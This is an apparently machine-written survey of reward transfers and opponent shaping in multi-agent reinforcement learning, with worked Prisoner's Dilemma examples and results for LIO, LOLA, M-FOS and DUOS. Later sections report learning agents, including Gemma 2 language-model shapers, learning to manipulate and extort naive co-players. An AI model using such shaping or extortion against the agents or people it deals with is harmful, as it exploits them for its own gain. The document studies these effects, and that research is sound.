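# How Learning Agents Shape One Another with Reward Transfers, and How Such Incentives Are Exploited

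## Reward transfers between learners and what counts as exploitation

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. A learning rule then adjusts the agent so that it tends to collect more reward in future. Researchers usually assume that the reward comes from the environment and that no agent can change it. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) dropped that assumption by letting agents give reward to one another as they learn. This is called a reward transfer, and it usually depends on what the recipient did.

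The agent that transfers reward is the giver, and the agent whose reward changes is the recipient. Economists call them principal and agent. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) connect reward transfer to the principal-agent problem of designing an employment contract that motivates an employee. A learning agent, however, might not read the terms and think them over as an employee can. The transferred reward becomes part of the total that its learning rule tries to increase, and its behaviour shifts gradually over many updates. A giver can therefore change what another agent learns to do, and researchers disagree on when this amounts to exploitation.

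*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward transfers among six language models in four social dilemmas, games in which self-interest pulls the players away from the outcome that would be best for them together. In the unmodified games, the newer models acted selfishly almost every time. When the models could propose and vote on contracts that moved points between players without creating any, they recovered about 80% of what universal selfishness had lost. The gains were uneven. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone is selfish and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off averaged 1.14 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45, so even GPT-4o did better than it would have if everyone had been selfish.

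### How learners respond to reward

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy-gradient methods change those probabilities directly. The agent plays an episode, meaning one run of the game from start to finish, and the learning rule makes an action more probable if a high total reward followed it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, write the step as

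$$(G - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$$

where $G$ is the total reward from that point on (later rewards count for less), $b$ is an estimate of what the agent could have expected anyway, and $\nabla \log \pi(a)$ is the direction that makes action $a$ more probable. Nothing in this formula records where the reward came from. A unit from another agent has the same effect as a unit from the environment.

Theorists often prefer to describe a learner by what it guarantees. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines regret after $n$ rounds as

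$$\max_{a}\;\frac{r_1(a)+\dots+r_n(a)}{n}\;-\;\frac{r_1(a_1)+\dots+r_n(a_n)}{n}$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the reward action $a$ would have earned in round $t$, and $a_t$ is the action the learner took. The formula compares the learner's average reward with that of the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret learner drives the difference to zero on every sequence of rewards, even one that an adversary picks. The standard example, exponential weights, keeps a weight for each action, raises the weight when the action would have earned a high reward, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. With $k$ actions, rewards between 0 and $h$, and a suitable learning rate, its regret is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/n}$.

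Exponential weights is also mean-based, so it rarely plays an action whose accumulated payoff is clearly behind the best. This is sensible in a stable environment, but an action that had high payoffs for a thousand rounds keeps its lead for a while after those payoffs stop. A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard, since it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, for any pair of actions. Hartline explains that, in practice, such a learner tracks payoffs separately for the rounds in which it played each action, so when it switches actions it starts gathering fresh data instead of relying on old totals.

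### One payment in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game in which reward transfers and their exploitation matter. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows their payoffs before any reward is transferred, with the giver's first and the recipient's second.

| | Recipient cooperates | Recipient defects |
|---|---|---|
| Giver cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
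| Giver defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting is better by exactly 1. Two ordinary learners therefore tend to end up defecting, with −2 each. That −2 is the no-transfer baseline, what each agent earns if no payments are possible. (Tewolde and colleagues use the same game with 3 added to every payoff, which changes none of the incentives.)

If the giver defects and transfers a reward of $p$ to the recipient for cooperating, the giver gets $-p$ and the recipient gets $-3+p$. Both would get −2 if the recipient defected instead, so the recipient gains by cooperating only if $p$ is above 1, and the giver gains only if $p$ is below 2.

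The learning rule gives the same threshold. If the recipient cooperates with probability $\theta$, its expected reward is $-2 + (p-1)\theta$. The slope in $\theta$ is $p-1$, so a policy-gradient learner moves toward cooperation when $p$ is above 1 and away from it when $p$ is below 1. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) derive this condition for the same payoffs in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*. The condition holds whether or not the giver defects, because cooperating lowers the recipient's reward before the transfer by 1 in either case.

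| Payment $p$ | Giver gets | Recipient gets | Giver's gain over −2 | Recipient's gain over −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −1.01 | −1.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.99 | −1.99 | −1.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

All three rows add up to −3, which is 1 better than mutual defection and 1 worse than mutual cooperation, since the giver is still defecting. The size of the transfer determines how the extra unit is divided and how fast the recipient learns. The slope is 0.01 for a transfer of 1.01 and 0.5 for a transfer of 1.5, so the recipient learns about fifty times more slowly with the smaller transfer. A giver that needs the recipient to learn quickly therefore has a selfish reason to transfer more.

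*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) defines a linear contract as one in which the giver pays the recipient a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the value that the recipient's action produces. If an action produces value $R$ and lowers the recipient's own reward by $c$, the recipient nets $\alpha R - c$ and the giver keeps $(1-\alpha)R$. In the example, the recipient's cooperation raises a defecting giver's reward from −2 to 0, so $R = 2$, and it lowers the recipient's own reward by 1, so $c = 1$. The recipient switches to cooperation when $2\alpha$ exceeds 1, which requires a share above one half. A payment of 1.5 is a share of three quarters.

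Suppose the recipient has learned to cooperate and the giver then stops transferring reward. The recipient now gets −3 and the giver gets 0. The slope is now −1, so the recipient gradually unlearns cooperation, but each round in which it still cooperates leaves it 1 below the baseline. A no-regret recipient has some protection because always defecting would have given it at least −2 per round, so its long-run average cannot stay below −2 by any lasting margin. Policy-gradient learners do not generally have this guarantee.

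The problem is partly one of commitment, which *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies among language models that trade in a shared game. The paper describes how non-binding agreements to pay a partner lead to the hold-up problem, in which agents hesitate to rely on future cooperation that the other side can withdraw. As a remedy, the models negotiate a set of contracts before anyone moves, including one in which they promise each other points from their final scores.

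### Where the payment comes from

The arithmetic above assumes a funded incentive, which comes out of the giver's own reward. A minted incentive adds to the recipient's reward without an equal loss to the giver. Lupu and Precup tried both in Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents strip an area bare. In the funded version, a gift of 1 reduced the giver's reward by 1. In one minted version, each agent started an episode with a budget of 40 that it could only give away. In another, it earned one unit of budget for every two apples it collected. Lupu and Precup point out that these budgets increase the total reward, so agents could pursue gifts and neglect the apples.

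In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a giver whose incentives are minted, not deducted from its own reward, has no reason to keep $p$ below 2, because it gets 0 once the recipient cooperates, whatever $p$ is. Minting also inflates the total reward. With a minted incentive of 1.5, the two rewards add up to −1.5, which looks better than the −2 from mutual cooperation, although the game itself still yields only −3. Willis and colleagues similarly complain that people who use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to encourage good behaviour, often do not explain where the extra reward comes from.

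In one of the best-known results, Yang and colleagues built LIO, an agent that learns what to pay by taking the recipient's learning into account. They paired it with an ordinary policy-gradient learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the pair settled on the same outcome as in the worked example: the recipient cooperated for pay, LIO defected, and their joint reward was near −3. But in that game, LIO's payments were not deducted from its own reward, and each was capped at 3. The experiment therefore shows that a giver can learn to buy cooperation while defecting, but not whether it would still do so if it had to spend its own reward, or how much it would pay.

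### Why paying looks like a mistake within one episode

The giver chooses an incentive, the incentive changes what the recipient learns, and the recipient's new behaviour affects the giver's reward. This is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the giver must allow for how the recipient will optimise in response. The giver may choose a single number, such as $p$, or an incentive function, which is a rule (often a neural network) that turns what the giver observes into a payment for each recipient.

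In the example, a defecting giver's expected reward is $-2 + (2-p)\theta$. Raising $p$ immediately lowers this reward by $\theta$ per unit of $p$, because the giver transfers more each time the recipient cooperates. The benefit comes later, as the recipient learns to cooperate more and $\theta$ rises, which increases the giver's expected reward by $2-p$ per unit of $\theta$.

Simply adding "give reward" to an agent's list of actions and training it with ordinary reinforcement learning tends to fail, and Yang and colleagues explain why. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by the reward that follows within the episode, but the recipient's policy changes only between episodes and usually needs many updates. The giver's score therefore includes the reward it gave up but none of the benefit from the change in the recipient's behavior.

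Suppose a recipient cooperates 10% of the time and the giver can pay it 1.5 for cooperating. The giver expects −1.95 if it pays and −1.8 if it does not, so not paying looks better by 0.15. If it pays anyway and the recipient learns to cooperate every time, the giver gets −1.5 with the payment and would get 0 without it. The better the payment works, the more the giver would gain in any single episode by withholding it. Yet a giver that never pays ends up at −2, which is worse than the −1.5 it gets by paying a recipient that has learned to cooperate.

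Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, prove that in games played once, combining any action with a funded gift leaves the giver strictly worse off than taking the same action without one, whatever the other players do. Consistent with this, Lupu and Precup found that gifting died away during training under all three of their schemes. The funded gifts still had an effect before they disappeared, and the agents that could make them avoided the collapse in apple harvests that the other agents went through. This was partly a side effect of training, which forced agents to take random actions, including gifts that reduced their own reward. The agents seem to have learned early to knock neighbours out of range to avoid making these gifts, and this skill later helped to limit overharvesting.

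The proof by Wang and colleagues does not apply to repeated games, where a recipient can make its behaviour depend on whether it received a gift. If the recipient reacts within the same episode, the giver can see the benefit before the episode ends. Yang and colleagues found that even in single-episode learning, agents with give-reward actions sometimes solved Escape Room, though results varied widely between runs. In this game, one agent can collect 10 at a door only if another loses 1 by pulling a lever. LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9 in the two-player version.

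### Which outcomes are exploitation?

The worked example can go wrong for somebody in several ways, and writers use "exploit" for only some of them.

The clearest case of exploitation is a recipient that ends up worse off than it would have been without any transfers. It still cooperates after the transfers stop, because it learned to, and gets −3. Yang and colleagues seem to mean something like this when they list as an open problem how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others.

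The usual terms for the Prisoner's Dilemma can mislead when agents can pay each other. Altmann and colleagues follow convention in calling a defector's payoff against a cooperator the payoff "for exploiting the other", and the cooperator's payoff the one "for being exploited". These terms fit when there are no payments. But a cooperator who receives a payment of 1.5 is half a unit better off than at the baseline, even though the outcome is in the same cell of the payoff table.

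A different complaint is that the giver takes the whole gain and leaves the recipient at the baseline. A payment of 1.01 comes close to this. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, found this outcome in a setting where any agent could veto a proposed contract. In equilibrium, the proposer collected the entire improvement, and the others were indifferent between signing and refusing. *Get It in Writing* describes this as "clearly unfair" in some applications and of no concern in others, such as a fleet of robots coordinating on locations. The paper does not call the outcome exploitation, and by the baseline test it isn't, since nobody has lost anything.

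Learning theorists use a third standard, based on the giver's gain rather than the recipient's loss. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy in advance when the other side responds as well as it can. Hartline calls a learning algorithm manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can keep getting more than that value. In the example, the giver's Stackelberg value is −1, which it approaches by defecting and paying barely more than 1. A giver who pays 1.01 forever therefore takes 99% of the gain without manipulating the recipient in Hartline's sense, because it never does better than −1.

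*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) applies the same idea and examines which learners are predictable without giving the other side an advantage. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) treats a learner's regret as a source of extra utility for an opponent who exploits the learner's update rule. The learner may still do at least as well as it would without transfers. Guruganesh and colleagues show that a giver who pays and then stops can leave both sides better off than the best fixed contract would, despite what they call "apparent exploitation" of the recipient. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the comparison, and the no-transfer baseline is the better test of harm to the recipient.

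The recipient can also take advantage of the giver. Suppose cooperating lowers the recipient's own reward by only 1, but the giver does not know this and tries to find out by raising its offer. A simple learner would start to shift toward cooperation at 1.01. A more strategic recipient could hold out, giving up half a unit for every round in which it refuses 1.5, until the giver concludes that no offer below 1.99 will work. The recipient then gets nearly the whole gain by misrepresenting itself. The final payoffs would be the same if the giver had offered 1.99 out of generosity, so the split alone does not show which happened. Lupu and Precup worry about a related case, in which givers end up "being exploited" by cheaters who accept gifts and return nothing.

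Finally, a payment can disrupt learning without enriching anyone in particular. Yang and colleagues' full condition is that the payment for cooperating must exceed the payment for defecting by more than 1. If the giver offers 1.5 for cooperation and a third party offers 0.6 for defection, the margin is only 0.9 and the recipient goes back to defecting. It then gets −1.4, slightly more than it got by cooperating, while the giver is back at −2. If the third party did this on purpose, sabotage is a better word than exploitation, because the third party need not gain anything and the recipient has not lost.

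Cooperation can also break down when no agent is trying to disrupt it. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, Yang and colleagues saw an agent that had been cleaning reliably stop for a while around episode 30,000. They attributed this to incentives for the wrong actions, which can arise because all the agents keep exploring. Altmann and colleagues made cooperation under LIO deteriorate just by rescaling the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the incentives LIO learns are tied to the size of the rewards. If every payoff in the example is multiplied by ten, cooperating lowers the recipient's payoff by 10, so an incentive of 1.5, which used to split the gain evenly, no longer changes what the recipient learns to do.

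## An agent that learns what to pay by following the other's learning step

Within a single episode, a payment only lowers the giver's reward, so a learner that considers only that episode soon stops paying. Yang and colleagues designed LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others) to account for what the recipient learns from the payment. A LIO agent observes how the recipient behaves after learning, then raises or lowers the payment depending on whether the change in behavior helped. Newer methods have overtaken LIO, but most later work on payments between learners either builds on its update or tries to outperform it.

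### The LIO update

A LIO agent has two parts that learn separately. Its policy picks ordinary actions and learns by policy gradient from all the reward the agent gets, including payments from others. Its incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' latest actions, and outputs a payment to each of those agents. Payments lie between 0 and a fixed cap, so a LIO agent can reward others but cannot fine them.

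Training repeats four steps:

1. All the agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, using its reward from the environment plus any payments.
3. The agents play a second episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the first.

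Take one giver and one recipient. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the recipient's policy and $\eta$ for those of the giver's incentive function. In step 2 the recipient moves to

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)\, G_t(\eta)$$

where $\beta$ is its learning rate and $G_t(\eta)$ is its total reward from time $t$ on, payments included. This is the ordinary policy-gradient step, and the payments enter only through $G_t$. In step 4 the giver tries to increase

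$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda L(\eta), \qquad L(\eta) = \sum_t \gamma^t\,|\text{payment}_t|$$

Here $r_t$ is the giver's environment reward in the second episode, $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and $L$ is the sum of the payments from the first episode. The cost coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much each unit paid counts against the giver. The giver bears the full cost when $\lambda = 1$, as with a funded incentive, and none of it when $\lambda = 0$, which makes the incentive minted.

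The giver's expected reward in the second episode does not depend on $\eta$ directly. The payments affect it only because they changed the recipient, so the giver needs the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\eta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] = (\nabla_\eta \hat\theta)^{\top}\; \nabla_{\hat\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\eta \hat\theta$ measures how the recipient's new policy would have changed if the payments had been slightly different, and the giver computes it by differentiating the recipient's update. The other factor measures how the giver's reward would change if the recipient's policy shifted a little. The giver estimates this from the second episode, much as in ordinary policy gradient, except that it credits the recipient's actions with the giver's reward. If a payment made the recipient more likely to pull a lever, and pulling the lever helped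 the giver, the product is positive and the giver raises the payment. With several recipients, the giver sums one such product for each, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of recipients.

Yang and colleagues also tried a version that reused the first episode for both updates instead of waiting for the second. In that version, the giver earned less and paid more than the recipient needed.

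All this assumes that the giver has access to the recipient's policy parameters and can differentiate its learning rule. A second version of LIO estimates the parameters by finding the policy that makes the recipient's observed actions most probable, then simulates the recipient's learning step. This version still requires access to the recipient's observations and environment rewards, and it assumes that the recipient learns by reinforcement.

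The charge $\lambda L$ applies only to the incentive function. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy should not bear the cost of payments it does not decide. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it means the policy learns as if the agent's payments were free, whatever $\lambda$ is.

### The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and what free payments do to it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the giver pays $p_C$ when the recipient cooperates and $p_D$ when it defects, and let $\theta$ now be simply the recipient's probability of cooperating. Leaving out discounting, which only multiplies the updates by constants, the recipient's step is

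$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta\,(p_C - p_D - 1)$$

The 1 is again the reward the recipient gives up by cooperating. When the recipient switches to cooperation, the giver's reward rises by 2, from −3 to −1 if the giver cooperates and from −2 to 0 if it defects. Raising $p_C$ therefore raises the giver's next reward at a rate of $2\beta$, and raising $p_D$ lowers it at the same rate. So LIO increases $p_C$ and decreases $p_D$ on every update. Eventually the gap between them passes 1 and the recipient starts to cooperate more. If both agents use LIO, each does this to the other, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two agents converge to mutual cooperation.

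The proof has no cost term, which matches the experiments, where payments are minted ($\lambda = 0$). Nothing in the update would make a giver stop at 1.01 or any other amount below the cap.

The proof does not hold once the cost is added back, because the giver weighs the full payment against the gain from a single learning step. The giver expects to pay $\theta p_C$ for cooperation, so the cost term pushes $p_C$ down at a rate of $\lambda\theta$ while the benefit pushes it up at $2\beta$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $p_C$ rises only while the recipient cooperates less than 20% of the time. Above that, $p_C$ falls, and once it drops below 1 the recipient drifts back towards defection.

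Mutual cooperation would still make sense with funded payments. If both agents cooperate and each pays the other 1.5, the payments cancel and each gets −1. But two learners would no longer be guaranteed to reach mutual cooperation.

In the experiment, the agents remembered the previous round and learned from sampled play over 60,000 episodes of five rounds each. Across 20 runs, two LIO agents came close to a joint reward of −2, the best possible.

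### Escape Room and Cleanup

Yang and colleagues tested LIO in two larger games, with very different charges for paying.

| Game | LIO agents | Runs | Cap on each payment | Cost coefficient $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Escape Room | 2 or 3 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleanup | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.0001 |

Escape Room comes closest to testing funded incentives. Even there, a separate optimiser handled the cost, with a learning rate one tenth of the main one, so the giver responded more slowly to the expense of paying than to its benefits.

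In Escape Room, an agent collects 10 at the door only if enough others are at the lever, and it loses 1 for any other move. The best total is 9 in the two-player game, which needs one agent at the lever, and 8 in the three-player game, which needs two. In both versions, ordinary policy-gradient agents stayed at the start or rushed for the door, and their total was negative. LIO agents came close to the best total in both. Those that had to estimate each other's policies did too, but they learned more slowly.

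Early in training, every agent could pay every other agent, but they later split into those that paid and those that were paid. By the end, the agents that pulled the lever still received payments for doing so, but they had stopped paying the agent that left by the door because paying it gained them nothing.

Cleanup, the game of apples and a dirty river, is harder to learn because the agents see only an image of the map. Each apple is worth 1 to the agent that picks it. Yang and colleagues made the dilemma harsher than in the standard game by fixing the agents' orientation. An agent had to leave the apples and stand at the river to clean it, which left the other free to eat. They used a 7-by-7 map and a 10-by-10 map where apples grew back more slowly.

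On both maps, one LIO agent became a full-time cleaner, while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of a centralised learner, which Yang and colleagues trained on the joint reward as an approximate upper bound. Ordinary learners learned to clean but then competed for the apples. LIO also outperformed agents with built-in inequity aversion, which lose some reward when they get more than the others.

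To find out which behavior the apple picker was rewarding, Yang and colleagues tested it with three scripted partners. One cleaned the river, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one wandered in the water. At episodes 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000, the picker gave clearly more reward to the successful cleaner than to the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses too. By then its real partner had stopped missing, so rewarding misses no longer had consequences that could correct the picker's behavior. A recipient that learned this could presumably have collected the reward without cleaning.

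### What happens to a partner that cannot pay back

In the results above, every agent could pay the others. When LIO was instead paired in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an ordinary learner, which has no incentive function, LIO defected while paying its partner to cooperate. Two LIO agents learn to cooperate with each other, but here nobody paid LIO to cooperate, so its policy learned to defect, as any ordinary learner's would. Before payments, LIO received roughly 0 and its partner roughly −3, for a joint reward near −3.

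Whether the partner lost out depends on what the payments are worth. If they count in full, the partner gained whenever they exceeded 1. But the payments were extra units created in the training signal. If the partner's owner cares only about the game's payoffs, that owner is 1 worse off per round than under mutual defection, while LIO's owner is 2 better off. This is why it matters what the currency of reward might be in the real world, as one of the conference reviewers asked.

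A one-sided version of Escape Room gives a clearer case of harm. One agent can collect 10 at the door only if its partner pulls the lever, and it loses 1 on every step until then. The partner loses 1 by moving and can earn nothing from the game itself. When both were ordinary learners, the partner stayed put and got 0. When the agent at the door used LIO, the pair came close to the maximum total of 9, but the partner's average reward, including transfers, was between −1 and 0, which is worse than it did without them.

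In an appendix, Yang and colleagues explain the curve by noting that payments in the early episodes biased the partner towards the lever. The partner explored less and less as training went on, so it kept pulling even when the payment no longer covered its loss of 1. LIO could learn to pay less without any plan to cheat, because its reward stayed high when it did. By the no-transfer baseline, this is exploitation.

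Most of the alternatives also failed in the one-sided game. A giver that learned on a slower timescale, holding its payments fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, did succeed, but it took much longer and worked only with a simple recipient that learned fast.

### Objections and known limits

The published reviews of the paper by Yang and colleagues were favourable but raised several doubts. One reviewer thought three agents were too few for the largest experiment and asked for five, seven or ten. The final paper adds a five-player Escape Room, in which three agents pull the lever and two leave. LIO reached the best total there as well, but Cleanup still had only two agents.

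The same reviewer wanted a comparison with social influence, a method that rewards agents for affecting what others do. Yang and colleagues compared LIO with it only indirectly. In earlier papers on the original five-agent Cleanup, inequity aversion scored about 250, while social influence scored about 200 after nearly twice as many steps. LIO had beaten inequity aversion, but in a different version of the game, so this is weak evidence that LIO would beat social influence.

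Another reviewer questioned the word "decentralized", because LIO agents seem to have access to the global state and to one another's actions. This reviewer also noted the lack of a systematic test of the cost coefficient. Perhaps agents fell into separate roles only because the coefficient was high, in which case lowering it would blur the roles and reduce the total reward. The roles in Cleanup were sharp even with a coefficient of 0.0001, which counts somewhat against this. But Yang and colleagues never varied the coefficient within one game with all else fixed, so the question stays open.

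The paper describes the coefficient as sensitive. The cost pushes payments towards zero from the start of training, before the recipient has had time to respond or the giver to notice. LIO never learns to pay if the coefficient is too large, and it may make large payments that achieve nothing if the coefficient is zero. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, but at 0.0001 a payment of 1 costs the giver only one ten-thousandth of an apple, so the giver is close to minting the reward it pays.

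LIO also looks ahead by only one learning step, so it undervalues payments whose effect builds up slowly. Yang and colleagues suggest holding the incentive function fixed while the recipient makes several updates, and differentiating through all of them. They also note that recipients cannot refuse a payment, and that a cleverer agent might accept some payments and reject others. A recipient with that option could have protected itself in the one-sided Escape Room if it could tell that the payments would shrink. They offer no remedy for the danger that agents misuse incentive functions, beyond linking it to research on reward tampering, which studies agents that interfere with the source of their own reward.

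Altmann and colleagues showed that rescaling the payoffs disrupts LIO, and their own method, DRIVE, does not learn how much reward to transfer. In DRIVE, an agent that does better than it expected announces its reward, and its neighbours reply with the difference between that reward and their own recent average. Both sides then adjust their rewards by that difference. If one agent keeps defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference is 3, and the adjustment leaves the defector with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the transfer by ten, so cooperation remains the better choice. However, every agent must follow the protocol, because a defector that never announces its reward never has to transfer any of it.

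### Shaping a learner through actions alone

A giver's payments are one way to steer what another agent learns. An older way is to behave so that the other agent's own experience pushes it in a useful direction. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced this idea, now known as opponent shaping, with an algorithm called LOLA. An ordinary or "naive" learner improves its policy as if the other agent stood still. A LOLA agent improves the reward it would get after the other agent has taken one naive learning step. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two agents' expected rewards and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ their policy parameters, this adds to agent 1's update a term proportional to

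$$(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$ measures how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes. The factor $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$ measures how much agent 1's behaviour alters the direction in which agent 2 learns. LIO's chain rule has the same structure, with agent 1's payments in place of its behaviour.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA's extra term is zero because defecting is better for agent 2 by exactly 1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1's choice of action therefore cannot influence agent 2's learning, although a payment can. LOLA needs a repeated game in which players remember the last round, so that an agent can base its next move on what the other did. In that game, with exact gradients, 81% of LOLA agents over 50 runs ended up playing consistently with tit-for-tat, which starts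 by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Naive learners did so in 21% of cases and mostly defected.

A LOLA agent models the other player as a naive learner, which is wrong when both players use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. This objection applies only partly to LIO. A LIO agent does update its policy by policy gradient, so another LIO agent that differentiates through that update models the policy's learning correctly, but ignores that the first agent's payments are also changing.

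LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed that limit with M-FOS, which treats a whole learning process as a game. In each move of this larger game, M-FOS chooses its policy for the next episode. The opponent updates after every episode, and M-FOS maximises its total reward over 100 updates. It doesn't need to differentiate the opponent's learning rule, although in these small games it does see the opponent's current policy. The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the LOLA rows taken from Foerster and colleagues and the M-FOS rows from Lu and colleagues.

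| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner with naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA with naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA with LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS with naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS with M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

LOLA earned more than the naive learner it played against, but left the learner better off than mutual defection would have. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between outright defection and a milder policy that kept some cooperation worthwhile. The learner always lagged a few updates behind these changes, and ended up with less than it could have secured by defecting every time.

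Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS against an opponent that always finds its best response before the next episode, so M-FOS could not benefit from the opponent learning slowly. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to zero-determinant extortion. An extortioner enforces a linear relationship between the two players' rewards that favours itself. The other player does best by cooperating, but most of the improvement goes to the extortioner. This resembles a payment of 1.01 for cooperation, except that the extortioner rewards the other player by occasionally cooperating and transfers nothing.

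In Foerster and colleagues' tests, an agent that anticipated LOLA's update gained nothing by doing so, but they warned that an adversary using global search might do better than one following gradients. Lu and colleagues' results with M-FOS supported this warning. When they trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, it scored −0.73 and LOLA scored −2.09. When they used a standard gradient method instead, the two agents scored about −1.03 and −1.02.

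### Language models and learned shaping rules

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) later found that extortion can be a stage on the way to cooperation. Learning-aware agents, which take others' learning into account, extorted naive learners, but when two learning-aware agents met, each one's pressure made the other more cooperative. A group had to include naive learners as well to reach cooperation, since groups made up only of learning-aware agents never got out of mutual defection.

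In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect without building any model of learning into the agents. They trained sequence models, networks that read the full history of a game, in 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. The models played half their games against another learning model and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told which they were facing. They therefore learned to work out the opponent's strategy and adapt to it within a single game.

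That ability made them vulnerable. When Weis and colleagues froze one such model and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they then trained two extortioners against each other, both became cooperative. Cooperation collapsed if the models were told whom they were facing, or if they never met the fixed strategies. The results held over 10 random seeds. The frozen-model result matters most for anyone deploying language models, which also adapt to what they read, because it shows that an agent can be shaped even when nobody is updating its weights.

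Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, ran the first shaping experiments on language models. They used two copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, each choosing its move by producing a single token. The naive copy saw the last round and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training covered several of its opponent's learning steps.

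Two naive copies settled on mutual defection, which earned each of them 1 per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, averaged over five seeds. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back sharply, held steady for a time to keep its opponent cooperating, and then slowly stopped cooperating. It did just as well against opponents that started out cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. A naive learner given a similar summary of past play did not gain this advantage, so the advantage came from training across the opponent's updates.

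The same method can help both sides. In Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can settle for a hare alone. Naive pairs chose the hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30 each, while pairs with a shaper reached 3.96 each. The shaper still pursued only its own reward, but in this game the best outcome for it was also the best for its partner. Garcia Segura and colleagues stress that they tested one small model, with fixed action tokens and no conversation. A model that can negotiate or make promises has more ways to shape its opponent, and perhaps more ways to notice when it is being shaped.

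Training can also make language models harder to exploit. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applied a shaping method called Advantage Alignment to a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using eight seeds and 256 games per seed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained models earned close to the cooperative payoff with each other and with an agent that always cooperated, and they defected against one that always defected. In a harder bargaining game, they also avoided exploitation by models that had learned selfishly. A shaper that cooperates for a while first, as the Gemma shaper did, would be a harder test than an opponent that always defects, which is easy to recognise.

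The newest approach, from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, is to train a network to serve as the learning rule. The network, called DUOS, takes in an agent's experience after each match and outputs a change to its policy. Once trained, DUOS needs only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen, whereas LIO and LOLA need information about the other agent at every update.

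In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the end of 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. With the payoffs used, those rates give the naive learner about 0.6 per round, compared with 1 under mutual defection. To check whether DUOS was shaping its opponent, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with its policy frozen after the first one. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation had come from the way DUOS kept changing its policy.

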